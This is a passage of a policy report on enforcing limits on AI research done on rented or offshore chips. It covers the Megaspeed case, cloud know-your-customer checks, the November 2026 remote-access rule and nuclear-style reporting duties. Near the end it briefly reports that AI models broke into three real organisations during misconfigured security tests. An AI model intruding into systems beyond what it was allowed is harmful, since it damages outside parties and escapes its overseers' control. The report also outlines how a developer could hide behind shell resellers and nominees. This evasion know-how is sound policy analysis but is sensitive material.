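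Rental is the hardest of the three to measure because contracts are private and no chip enters China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million) and attributes most of that to domestic companies and rented capacity together. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents were available to rent worldwide, but that figure covers the whole market, including customers outside China. Megaspeed's imports and Tencent's lease total 236,000 chips. Even if Chinese customers used only part of Megaspeed's share, rental is probably not a minor channel compared with smuggling.

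In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and BIS issued a rule the following month. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. By 11 May 2026 Commerce had licensed the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, including 150,000 to Tencent and 75,000 to Alibaba, but none had shipped. Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. It still sells weaker chips there, worth $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026 according to the journalist Eastland.

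The Justice Department announced the $160 million smuggling case on 8 December 2025, the same day that Trump said he would allow H200 sales. The same model of chip could therefore be contraband or a legal import, depending on whether its buyer had a licence. Alibaba rented from Megaspeed and received approval to buy H200s. American officials also suspect it of receiving smuggled chips through another intermediary, which it denies.

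### Who noticed, and how long did action take?

Megaspeed received its first chips about five months after signing its first contract with Apex. A provider with idle chips could serve a new customer much sooner. Megaspeed could grow so fast because American suppliers were free to sell to a company they believed was Singaporean. The draft treaty's ban on chip sales to non-party states would have slowed a similar company in one of those states.

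Commerce says its own monitoring led it to Megaspeed in 2024. Journalists later pieced together how the company operated from customs data, company registers and visits to its sites. CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* reports that, in another case, Singapore raided 22 locations in February 2025 after an anonymous tip about servers that had passed through the country. Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use the servers.

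Much of this evidence exists because the companies traded openly. Reporters could read about Apex's security over Speedmatrix in corporate filings. A party secretly breaking an AI agreement would have every reason to avoid such filings, so outsiders would probably find a hidden rental harder to detect than the known ones. In every case here, investigators were following chips, money or ownership. None of the published accounts describes an official discovering a forbidden experiment on rented chips, because American law restricted the hardware, not any line of research.

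Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed 29 months after its first recorded imports. The Justice Department alleges that one group's smuggling scheme also lasted more than two years, from September 2023 to November 2025. But officials had known about Megaspeed for much of the 29 months, and had inspected it within about a year of the first imports. Most of the delay came after the inspection, when agencies disagreed about what to do and the legal status of offshore rental was unsettled, so better detection would not have shortened that part.

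Singapore's position shows what to expect from a host state that has not adopted the restriction itself. After the listing, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said, "We do not enforce America's export controls," according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. He added that Singapore did not want companies to use it as a conduit and was investigating whether Megaspeed had broken Singaporean law. Singapore had asked Washington for information and received only some of it. Singapore is friendly to the United States and was trying to help, but a non-party state that profited from hosting restricted research could refuse to help.

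China, the customers' home state, took no part in enforcing the chip controls. It had no duty to stop Alibaba renting American chips, and it had an interest in the results. If China and the United States had both joined an AI agreement, Beijing would have to investigate such a case, and it has powers over Alibaba's staff and records that American officials lack. The chip cases therefore don't test enforcement by the customer's home state, which is the strongest means of enforcement that a treaty would add.

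## Can checks on cloud customers stop restricted research on rented chips?

A cloud provider signs a contract with its customer before any research starts, takes the payment and can switch off the chips. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule would require the provider to find out who the customer is and who owns or controls it, as banks have had to do for decades. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposes such a rule to give the US government early warning of frontier AI development and to close the rental gap in its chip controls. It also argues that rental allows finer control than a sale, because a provider can limit a customer's computing power and suspend access at any time, while a seller cannot easily take back a chip.

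### How would the checks work, step by step?

Proposals differ in detail, but a full scheme has six steps:

1. The provider identifies the customer. It collects a company's registration papers, address and payment details and compares them with independent records.
2. It traces the beneficial owner. If a holding company owns the customer, the provider finds out who owns the holding company, and continues until it reaches human beings.
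3. It checks whether the order exceeds a compute trigger, the amount of computing power above which stricter duties apply.
4. While the chips are running, it looks for signs of a large training run.
5. It keeps records and reports customers who exceed the trigger or behave suspiciously to a government office.
6. It refuses a customer who will not answer its questions, and suspends one who breaks the rules.

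How well customer checks work depends heavily on how much computing power triggers them. Egan and Heim wanted the threshold to capture frontier models, spare other developers and change with the technology. A ban on research would need a much lower threshold because many experiments are small. The MIRI draft's limit for unmonitored chips, 16 H100-equivalents, would be a natural choice. Renting 16 H100s cost about $32,000 a month at October's transaction price, so even this threshold would exempt nearly all private individuals and many small businesses from the checks.

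The trigger for a check can be the number of chips a customer uses at one time or the total computation over the rental. The first is easier to apply because the provider knows the number when it signs the contract. The second also covers a customer who rents a modest cluster for a long time.

### What can a provider see of the work?

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers can learn how much computation a job used and what type of job it was without reading the customer's data. Providers already have most of the information they need.

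A cloud provider can calculate an upper limit on a customer's computation from the invoice alone. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days could perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations at 16-bit precision, so the provider would know that a run above the draft treaty's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP was possible. Power use and network traffic help the provider identify the type of job. In a large training run, all the chips are busy for days or weeks and exchange results at regular intervals. When a company serves a finished model to the public, the load usually rises and falls with demand, and small groups of chips work separately.

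Neither kind of information shows what the customer is trying to discover. Customers encrypt their files and network traffic, and recent chips, including the H100, offer confidential computing, which protects data from the provider even while the chip is processing it. The provider may see that somebody trained a model for a week, but not whether the training method was banned. Automated research is even harder to recognise, because agents that mostly run finished models could look like ordinary business use of AI.

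A provider can see more when it runs the training software, as on a managed platform. With bare-metal rental, the customer gets whole machines and installs its own software, so the provider sees little beyond power, traffic and the bill. No provider can see what its customer has rented elsewhere, so a government office would have to add up the reports from different providers.

### How did American law approach cloud customers before November 2026?

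American checks on cloud customers began as a measure against hacking. Foreign hackers were renting American servers for their attacks and abandoning them before investigators could identify the renters. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers, which rent out computing power, to verify their foreign customers' identities.

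President Biden extended the checks to AI in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Providers would have to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The order set an interim reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the level at which the draft treaty bans training. A thousand H100s would need eight years to perform that much computation.

Commerce combined the two orders in a proposed rule of 29 January 2024. The rule would have required providers to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of a foreign customer or exercised substantial control over it, and to report large training runs within 15 days. It would also have required foreign resellers of American cloud services to make the same identity checks, and American providers to drop resellers that failed to. The proposal did not cover foreign providers that sold capacity in their own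 data centres.

Commerce took comments on its proposed rule until April 2024 but does not appear to have issued a final one. In January 2025, Trump revoked the Biden order that had directed Commerce to require the training reports. Trump's 2021 order still called for identity checks.

That May, Commerce announced that it was abandoning Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). It also issued guidance in three documents, on chips used to train AI models, on diversion and on China's own advanced chips (Akin Gump, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025). In the document on training, Commerce warned suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew a foreign cloud provider would train models for a Chinese company for use in weapons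 of mass destruction or military intelligence. It did not restrict ordinary commercial rental. Commerce also told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts (The National Law Review), which is far more power than a site with a thousand H100s would use.

A January 2026 US rule that opened the way for sales of H200 chips to China requires buyers, as a condition of sale, to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). An agreement that allowed some chip sales to non-party states could impose the same condition on their cloud providers.

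The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS can control. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) explains that the bill would restrict nothing until BIS wrote rules on which customers and chips it covered. The Senate version, S. 3519, was awaiting a vote at the end of July.

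### What does the November 2026 rule require?

BIS issued a restriction on 16 November without waiting for the bill. The interim rule took effect three days later, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who said they had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. WilmerHale reads the announcement as a sign that government agencies disagreed about the rule.

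The rule's new section 744.24 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to covered companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 scores 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit, as would 334 of the newer B200 chips, according to the National Law Review.

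The rule also binds foreign data-centre operators that already have the chips. BIS counts a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a transfer, which needs a licence even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. Operators that were already renting large amounts to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. WilmerHale points out that the rule has no exception for American companies' data centres abroad, so Oracle would presumably need a licence to keep leasing to Tencent in Southeast Asia.

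Suppliers must obtain evidence that the data centre they supply checks who owns or controls the companies renting from it. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the government presumes that the supplier knew of a restricted use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers must warn recipients that a later change of use may need a licence.

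The rule also covers some indirect access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a licence may be needed when the direct customer is not from a covered country but trains models for a company that is. Spreading the work over several sites does not avoid the limit if the sites operate as a single pool.

The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, provided the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify. The National Law Review identifies a larger gap in section 744.24, which does not apply to data centres inside the United States. A Chinese company could rent a thousand chips in Virginia without triggering it. The unfinished 2024 proposal would have required an identity check there.

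A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips will be used for. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent company are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports.

The 12-million limit would be too high for an AI agreement. It is about 47 times the MIRI draft's limit for unmonitored chips, and it caps capacity but not how long a customer may use it. At 40% utilisation, 757 H100s could complete a training run at the treaty's ban threshold in 39 days, or nine in a year. The rule also depends on the customer's nationality, not the research. A British firm could rent 10,000 chips in Malaysia for research that an agreement banned, and section 744.24 would not apply unless the work was for a company from a covered country.

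BIS may also have exceeded its authority. WilmerHale says it is unclear whether existing law lets BIS regulate all the services the rule covers, since BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing it needed a new power. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable".

### What would Congress add?

The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the doubt about authority, but the House and Senate disagree about which services it should cover. The Senate bill covers only infrastructure as a service, in which a customer rents machines and runs its own software. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that this is too narrow, because the same customer could train a model on a managed platform instead. IAPS wants the Senate to add platform as a service,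 including any managed service for training, fine-tuning or running an AI model. Without that change, the bill would leave out the services on which providers can see most of what their customers do.

The House text also appears to cover software as a service, meaning programs used over a network. IAPS thinks this could let BIS control foreign access to American AI models. Commerce has already told Anthropic that it needs a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals, and Anthropic responded by shutting off access. IAPS considers it unclear whether existing powers cover remote use of a model. Remote use matters for automated research because an offshore site could get its agents as a service from a developer abroad and need fewer chips of its own. A KYC rule limited to rented machines would not cover those agents.

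By early December, another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, had a better chance of passing first. It would restrict chip sales to China and remote access by Chinese companies. Lau and colleagues describe a revised version that would permanently ban both for the most advanced chips, while Eastland reports a sales ban of at least 18 months. Congressional leaders and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act on tracking chips. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

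### How well do identity checks work in finance?

*Global Shell Games* (2014), by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, describes the best test of customer checks, an experiment on firms that set up shell companies. A shell company has no real business of its own and can hide the person behind a payment or contract. International standards require these firms to identify the real owners of the companies they set up.

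The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to form a company. They sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries and varied the messages at random. Some seemed to come from low-risk customers, while others suggested corruption or terrorist financing. Some mentioned the international rules, and some offered to pay extra to avoid them. The researchers recorded whether each firm replied and which identity documents it demanded. They did not buy the companies.

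In 48% of replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for no identity document at all. Many firms took little notice of obvious signs of crime. Mentioning the rules did not make firms more likely to follow them, and offering to pay extra made them less likely to demand certified documents. Firms in tax havens were stricter than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

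A newly formed reseller of computing power would start with such a company. The cloud provider could collect genuine registration papers and still not know who was behind the company. A customer who needs secrecy can also offer to pay above the market price, a temptation that worked in the experiment.

Official registers of beneficial owners are only a partial solution. In 2022 the European Union's highest court struck down general public access to such registers, and in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners. Ownership may also be the wrong thing to check, since Alibaba's subsidiary prepaid Megaspeed hundreds of millions of dollars without needing to own any of its shares.

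Identity checks have not stopped large-scale money laundering. A 2011 study by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system, probably around 0.2%. But the seizure rate does not measure how many criminals the checks deter or how much evidence the checks produce for later cases.

The comparison is probably too pessimistic for large clusters. Almost any lawyer or agent can form a company cheaply, whereas renting a thousand H100s costs about $2 million a month and far fewer firms can supply them. Regulators could inspect these firms regularly. They could also repeat the experiment by sending fictitious customers to providers, and penalise the providers that failed to ask the right questions. More firms can supply the smallest rentals, just above 16 H100s, so a failure rate like that of banks is more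 plausible there.

### What would happen if a developer used a new reseller?

Suppose the United States and China have both joined an agreement, and a Chinese developer wants to do banned research. It has an agent form a company in a third country. The company presents itself as a reseller and orders a six-month rental of 1,000 H100s. At October's transaction price, the rental costs $12 million, and in six months the chips could complete six training runs at the ban threshold.

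A careful provider would notice that the reseller is only a few weeks old, has no other customers and wants to spend millions of dollars. It would ask who owns the reseller, where the money comes from and who will use the chips. The reseller might name a nominee, who holds the shares for somebody else. If the provider stopped there, its records would be complete but have the wrong name, much like SCOPE's records of its customer in Dubai.

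Questions about the money and the end user are harder to satisfy. If the reseller refuses to answer, the missing information counts as a warning sign against the supplier under the November rule. If the reseller lies convincingly and the supplier resolves every warning sign, the supplier may lack the knowledge that the rule requires. The 1,000 chips total 15.8 million TPP, which is above the rule's limit, but the limit has no effect if nobody connects the chips to the Chinese developer.

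Each rule would then have a different effect depending on the provider:

| Rule | Provider in a party state | Provider in a non-party state that depends on US chips | Provider in a non-party state with no such dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce's 2024 proposal, had it taken effect | An American provider must identify the reseller's owners, but the training runs are too small to report | No effect, unless it resells an American provider's service | No effect |
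| November 2026 rule | A licence is necessary if the data centre is outside the United States, uses US-controlled chips and knows of the developer | A licence is necessary if the provider or its supplier knows of the developer | No effect |
| Remote Access Security Act | No effect until BIS writes rules | No effect until BIS writes rules | No effect |
| Agreement with a KYC duty above 16 H100-equivalents | The provider must trace the owner, report the order and refuse it if the answers are inadequate | Applies only if chip suppliers make the checks a condition of sale | No effect |
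| MIRI draft's rules on chips | The state must declare and monitor the cluster, whoever rents it | Parties normally may not sell the provider more chips | No effect |

If the developer came from a party outside the 22 embargoed countries and Macau, the November rule would have no effect in any column.

In a party state, KYC would mainly support chip monitoring. If inspectors found forbidden work on a declared cluster but saw only a reseller's name on the account, they could use the payments and contacts in the provider's records to trace the developer. An early report could also stop the project before its first training run.

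Know-your-customer (KYC) checks could help more where the provider is in a non-party state but depends on American chips. The treaty does not bind this provider, but its suppliers can refuse to sell to it unless it checks its customers. The threat of losing future chips is less effective against a provider that has already bought enough of them, or whose government orders it to ignore American rules. If the MIRI draft's ban on chip sales to non-parties applied in full, suppliers also could not offer further sales in return for cooperation.

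Few providers are likely to be wholly independent of American technology now. The National Law Review explains that American controls also cover some foreign-made advanced chips, even when they are built into a foreign server. BIS warned in its 2025 guidance that some of China's own advanced chips might have been made in breach of American rules. If the United States and China were both parties, a non-party would need another source of advanced chips to escape the influence of both, though it could still use chips delivered before the agreement.

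Even then, the developer would be in a party state. Chinese officials could trace the $12 million from its accounts, question its staff and punish it for doing banned research. But they would need a reason to investigate, and could not expect a report from a provider that asked its customers no questions.

### Would the checks be too costly or intrusive?

Providers would have to pay for the checks. Holland & Knight expects the November rule to place a significant burden on chip designers, exporters, cloud providers and data centres. For comparison, LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, estimated in 2023 that financial firms in the United States and Canada spent $61 billion a year complying with financial crime rules.

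Banks must check hundreds of millions of accounts, though, while a compute trigger would exempt most cloud customers from checks. A few hours of staff time would add little to the cost of a rental contract worth $2 million a month, but proportionally more to one worth $32,000, where a small provider might have to trace foreign owners for a university or start-up. A scheme could reduce this burden by requiring basic identity checks at 16 H100-equivalents and deeper investigation only for larger or suspicious orders. But a developer doing small experiments could also use any exemption for small customers.

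The privacy objection is that providers would watch their customers and pass information to governments. A company might reasonably fear that reports about its training runs would reveal its plans to a competitor or a foreign state. Heim and colleagues' approach limits this harm by relying on the amount and type of computation, without opening files or prompts. A law could also require providers to report only to their own government and restrict who uses the reports. These limits would protect honest customers, but a provider that cannot read the work cannot enforce a ban on particular research methods, even if it checks customers' identities.

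Some businesses also fear losing customers to countries with weaker rules. Industry leaders made a similar complaint about the AI Diffusion Rule, which was broader than KYC. In FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*, the president of the Information Technology Industry Council said the rule threatened to fragment supply chains and discourage the use of American technology. IAPS cites reports that Chinese companies could be renting 670,000 H100-equivalents remotely. Renting that many around the clock at October's H100 price would cost about $16 billion a year, which is enough to explain the concern.

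An agreement would reduce this problem because competitors in every party state would face the same duty. The chip shortage would also help, since a provider that turned away a suspicious customer could often find another. But the shortage did not protect the Asian data centres left without Chinese tenants, and an operator with empty halls and large debts has a strong reason not to check its customers closely.

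A non-party state might compete for business by promising secrecy, as tax havens did with banking. The shell-company experiment gives some reason to think this advantage may not last. Tax havens had been under international pressure for years to clean up their company registration, and when Findley and his colleagues wrote to firms there, those firms asked for identification more often than firms in the countries that had applied the pressure.

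## Can firms be made to report research by their foreign subsidiaries and contractors?

A party to an AI agreement could require the firms under its authority to report any restricted research that others do for them abroad. The firm paying for the research knows what is being researched and for whom, which a cloud provider may not know. The main AI laws do not require such reports yet, but states already declare some nuclear research to international inspectors, and American firms have to report or account for several kinds of activity abroad.

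### What must states declare about nuclear research in other countries?

The IAEA's inspection agreements originally focused on the material and sites that states had declared. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) describes how North Korea and Romania secretly separated plutonium at sites the agency inspected, while inspectors were away. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text that a state can add to its inspection agreement to give inspectors more information and access.

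Article 2.a.(i) of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) requires a state to describe and locate certain nuclear research "carried out anywhere". The state must have at least one of these links to the research:

- It funds the research, for example through a grant to a foreign university.
- It specifically authorises the research, for example by licensing a private project.
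- It controls the research, for example because it owns the laboratory.
- Somebody does the research on its behalf, as a foreign contractor might.

The IAEA's non-binding *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) call for a separate entry for each organisation and location, including those in other countries. In one worked example, the fictional state of Ruritania declares a study of nuclear waste in another fictional state, Uratopia, because Ruritanian specialists take part in it.

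The article covers work to develop processes such as enriching uranium or running a reactor. It leaves out research that uses nuclear material, which the older agreements already cover. Private research has weaker rules:

| | At home | In another country |
|---|---|---|
| Research with a link to the state | The state must declare it | The state must declare it |
| Private research with no such link | The state must make "every reasonable effort" to report it, in a few sensitive fields | The state has no duty |

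If an AI agreement copied these rules, a government would have to declare a laboratory it funded in a non-party state, but not one funded by a private firm. The agreement could close part of this gap by requiring firms to get a licence for controlled research anywhere. The state would then have to declare the work because it had specifically authorised it.

The protocol also exempts "theoretical or basic scientific research". Under the guidelines, a state should declare research if success would have a direct application that would help to develop one of the listed nuclear processes. Computer simulations can therefore count as declarable research. Most work on training methods would meet a similar test for AI, because developers can use a better method almost immediately.

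A state makes its first declaration within 180 days and then updates it by 15 May each year to cover the previous calendar year. A project that starts on 1 January can therefore go unreported for more than 16 months. In that time a thousand H100s could complete 17 training runs at the MIRI draft's ban threshold.

Inspectors do not check every entry, but they can ask to visit a declared research site to resolve a question or an inconsistency, normally with 24 hours' notice. If the site is in another country, the declaring state has no power to let them in, so it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them by other means.

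### How well have these declarations worked?

The best public evidence comes from South Korea. In December 2002 and April 2003, the government refused to let inspectors visit a laser research centre at a state nuclear institute. The country's Additional Protocol took effect in February 2004. That August, in its first declaration under the protocol, the government disclosed that scientists at the institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. It said it had learned of the experiments only in June, and that nobody above the institute's president had authorised them. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), about 14 scientists took part and made 200 milligrams of enriched uranium.

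The duty to declare probably prompted South Korea's government to question its own laboratories. A similar duty on firms could make a head office find out what its subsidiaries are doing. But South Korea's declaration left out some work on turning uranium into metal, which only the inspections revealed. The government also declared a chemical enrichment experiment from 1979 to 1981 only after the agency asked about it on the basis of public information.

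South Korea's experiments took place at home and used uranium, so the government should have reported them under its original agreement anyway. There is no comparable public test of how well states declare research done abroad. The agency keeps declarations confidential, so outsiders cannot count the foreign sites they list.

Nuclear inspectors also take a long time to reach conclusions about a whole country. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that the agency has drawn its "broader conclusion", a finding that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, for 75 states. It is still evaluating 63 others that have an Additional Protocol in force. States can also stop applying the protocol. Iran began applying it provisionally in January 2016 and stopped in February 2021, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024).

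Nuclear-weapon states have negotiated narrower versions. The version published by the UK government (2024) covers state-linked research, wherever it takes place, only if it is for, with or otherwise relevant to a non-nuclear-weapon state. An AI agreement would not work with a similar exception for the United States and China, since they have most of the leading laboratories.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention report on contractors more directly. They agreed to describe their biological defence research every year, including the objectives and costs of work by contractors, on forms published by the United Nations (2012). A state with no such research sends a "null report". This is useful because a government that hides a programme then has to make a false statement instead of staying silent.

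A reporting duty also needs an up-to-date definition of what to report. *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (2022), a study by the Vienna research centre VCDNP, found that in 25 years the International Atomic Energy Agency had never used the procedure for updating the protocol's lists of equipment and activities. AI methods change much faster than centrifuges, so an agreement that listed particular training methods would need revising at least every year.

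### How do American rules follow firms and people abroad?

The US Department of Energy's Part 810 rules, *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities*, apply to everyone under American jurisdiction who helps foreign nuclear programmes, even indirectly. Much of the help that Americans give to about 50 approved destinations needs no individual permission, but they must report it within 30 days of starting. The report names the foreign client and describes the work, its location and when it should finish (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022). The American must also have an agreement that restricts the client's freedom to pass the technology on. Employees need not report if their employer has to, which implies that an American who works directly for a foreign company may have to report the work themselves.

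The export rule *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires US persons to get a licence before they support nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles or certain military intelligence services. Support includes performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may help. US persons are American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, companies formed under American law, and anyone in the United States. The rule therefore covers the American staff of a foreign subsidiary, though not the subsidiary itself.

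In October 2022 the government extended this rule to work on advanced chip factories in China. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, then told its American staff to stop serving customers there. The rule thus changed a foreign company's behaviour through its American employees. The government later exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain friendly countries, including the Netherlands. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed to extend the rule to more military and intelligence customers. The rule's list of restricted activities does not include ordinary AI research.

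Since January 2025 the Treasury has also required Americans to report some investments in Chinese companies that develop chips, quantum technology or AI. For AI, the reporting duty generally applies to companies whose models are trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, and the Treasury bans investment in companies whose models exceed 10²⁵. An American parent must report investments by any foreign company it controls and take all reasonable steps to stop that company from making banned investments. The rule can cover a firm that sets up a Chinese subsidiary or joint venture, but generally not one that just buys research from a Chinese contractor.

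The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, best known for banning bribes to foreign officials, also regulates company accounts. A company with securities on an American exchange must keep records that accurately reflect its transactions and have controls over how its money is spent. If it holds more than half the votes in a foreign subsidiary, it is responsible for the subsidiary's records and controls too. If it holds half or less, it need only make a reasonable, good-faith effort to use its influence to get the other company to adopt proper controls.

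| Rule | Who has the duty | What they must do | When | Maximum criminal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 810 | People and firms under US jurisdiction | Report the client, the work and its location | Within 30 days of starting | 10 years in prison, or life for intent to harm the United States or aid a foreign nation |
| US-persons rule | US persons anywhere | Get a licence | Before starting | 20 years and $1 million |
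| Outbound investment rule | US persons, including for foreign companies they control | Report the investment | Within 30 days of completing it | 20 years and $1 million |
| Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (accounts) | Companies with securities on US exchanges | Keep accurate records and controls | All the time | 20 years and $5 million for a person, $25 million for a company |

The accounting duty would be useful against contract research. A company that paid a foreign laboratory for banned experiments and recorded the fee as marketing would breach the duty, even if the laboratory had done nothing illegal. Prosecutors could prove the offence from the company's books without entering the host country. But the law applies only to companies with securities on American exchanges, and some leading AI developers have been private.

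### What do current AI laws ask about affiliates and contractors?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, anyone the developer controls, or anyone with the same controlling owner. A developer therefore cannot avoid these duties by moving revenue to a sister company. But SB 53 does not require it to list its contractors or its affiliates' research.

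Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. This is relevant to automated research, which a developer's agents would do internally. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The law protects employees who manage these risks if they blow the whistle, but it does not protect contractors.

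New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses similar definitions. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU AI Act makes a firm responsible for a model that it commissions from a foreign laboratory and places on the European market under its own name, because the act's definition of a provider includes a firm that "has" a model developed. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model's training reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the act exempts models developed only for scientific research, and most research done before a model reaches the market. An offshore laboratory that sent its findings home and sold nothing in Europe would probably have no duties under the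 act.

The thresholds are also too high for the sites that matter here. A thousand H100s would need almost ten months to reach even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and many useful experiments use a tiny fraction of that compute.

A bill in the US Congress may come closer to addressing the problem. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both houses from January, though President Trump could still veto the bill. It would help against offshoring only if its requirements also covered work by a developer's foreign subsidiaries and contractors.

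### How much do clients know about their contractors' work?

A reporting duty works only if the client can find out what its contractor is doing. This can be difficult, as the US government discovered when it funded virus research in Wuhan. From 2014 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, to study bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth passed about $600,000 to the Wuhan Institute of Virology through a subaward, an agreement under which a grant recipient pays somebody else to do part of the work.

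In January 2023 the inspector general of the US health department published an audit of the grants. NIH had told EcoHealth to report immediately if an altered virus grew more than ten times as much as the original. EcoHealth's progress report for the fifth year was due in September 2019, but NIH did not receive it until August 2021. NIH concluded that the report described an experiment EcoHealth should have reported immediately. EcoHealth disputed this conclusion. NIH then asked for the laboratory notebooks, and EcoHealth passed the request to the Wuhan institute, which did not supply them.

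The auditors found that neither NIH nor EcoHealth had monitored the work effectively. They did not investigate the origin of COVID-19, and NIH said that the viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to have become the pandemic virus. In September 2023 the health department barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years, but the institute still did not hand over the notebooks.

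NIH later required foreign subaward recipients to provide access to their notebooks and data at least once a year. In 2025 it stopped making new foreign subawards while it designed a system to fund foreign partners directly. An AI client could go further and have the contractor send its code and experiment records home every week, since copying them costs almost nothing. If the host government later closed the laboratory to outsiders, the client would lose only a few days of records.

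In 2026 Irregular, a security firm that AI developers hire to test their models, ran tests in which the models entered the systems of outside companies. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, at least three months earlier. A legal deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident does not speed up discovery, so a reporting duty should also set a deadline for the contractor to tell its client.

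### What would a reporting duty for AI research look like?

An AI agreement could require each party to pass a law with these features:

| Feature | Possible rule | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Firms in a party state, and nationals who work for a foreign employer that does not report | Part 810 |
| Which work | AI research abroad on more than 16 H100-equivalents that the firm funds, authorises, controls or has done on its behalf | Additional Protocol, extended to private firms |
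| What they report | Location, purpose, chips, cloud provider, subcontractors and who receives the results | IAEA guidelines and Part 810 |
| When | Before the work starts, within 15 days of a major change, and a signed report every three months even if there is nothing to declare | Null reports on biological research |
| Records | The contractor sends copies home every week and reports incidents to its client within a day | NIH's rule on notebooks, with a shorter interval |
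| Penalty | Prison for a knowingly false report, fines for careless omissions | Part 810 and the accounting rules |

The duty should cover all AI research above the chip limit, including legal research. Otherwise, a firm might argue that it did not have to report a project because its training method was not restricted, and a court would have to settle a difficult technical question. Under the wider duty, prosecutors would only have to prove that the firm knowingly left out a laboratory it was paying for. Smaller projects would need a separate rule, such as a duty to report research on a restricted method at any scale.

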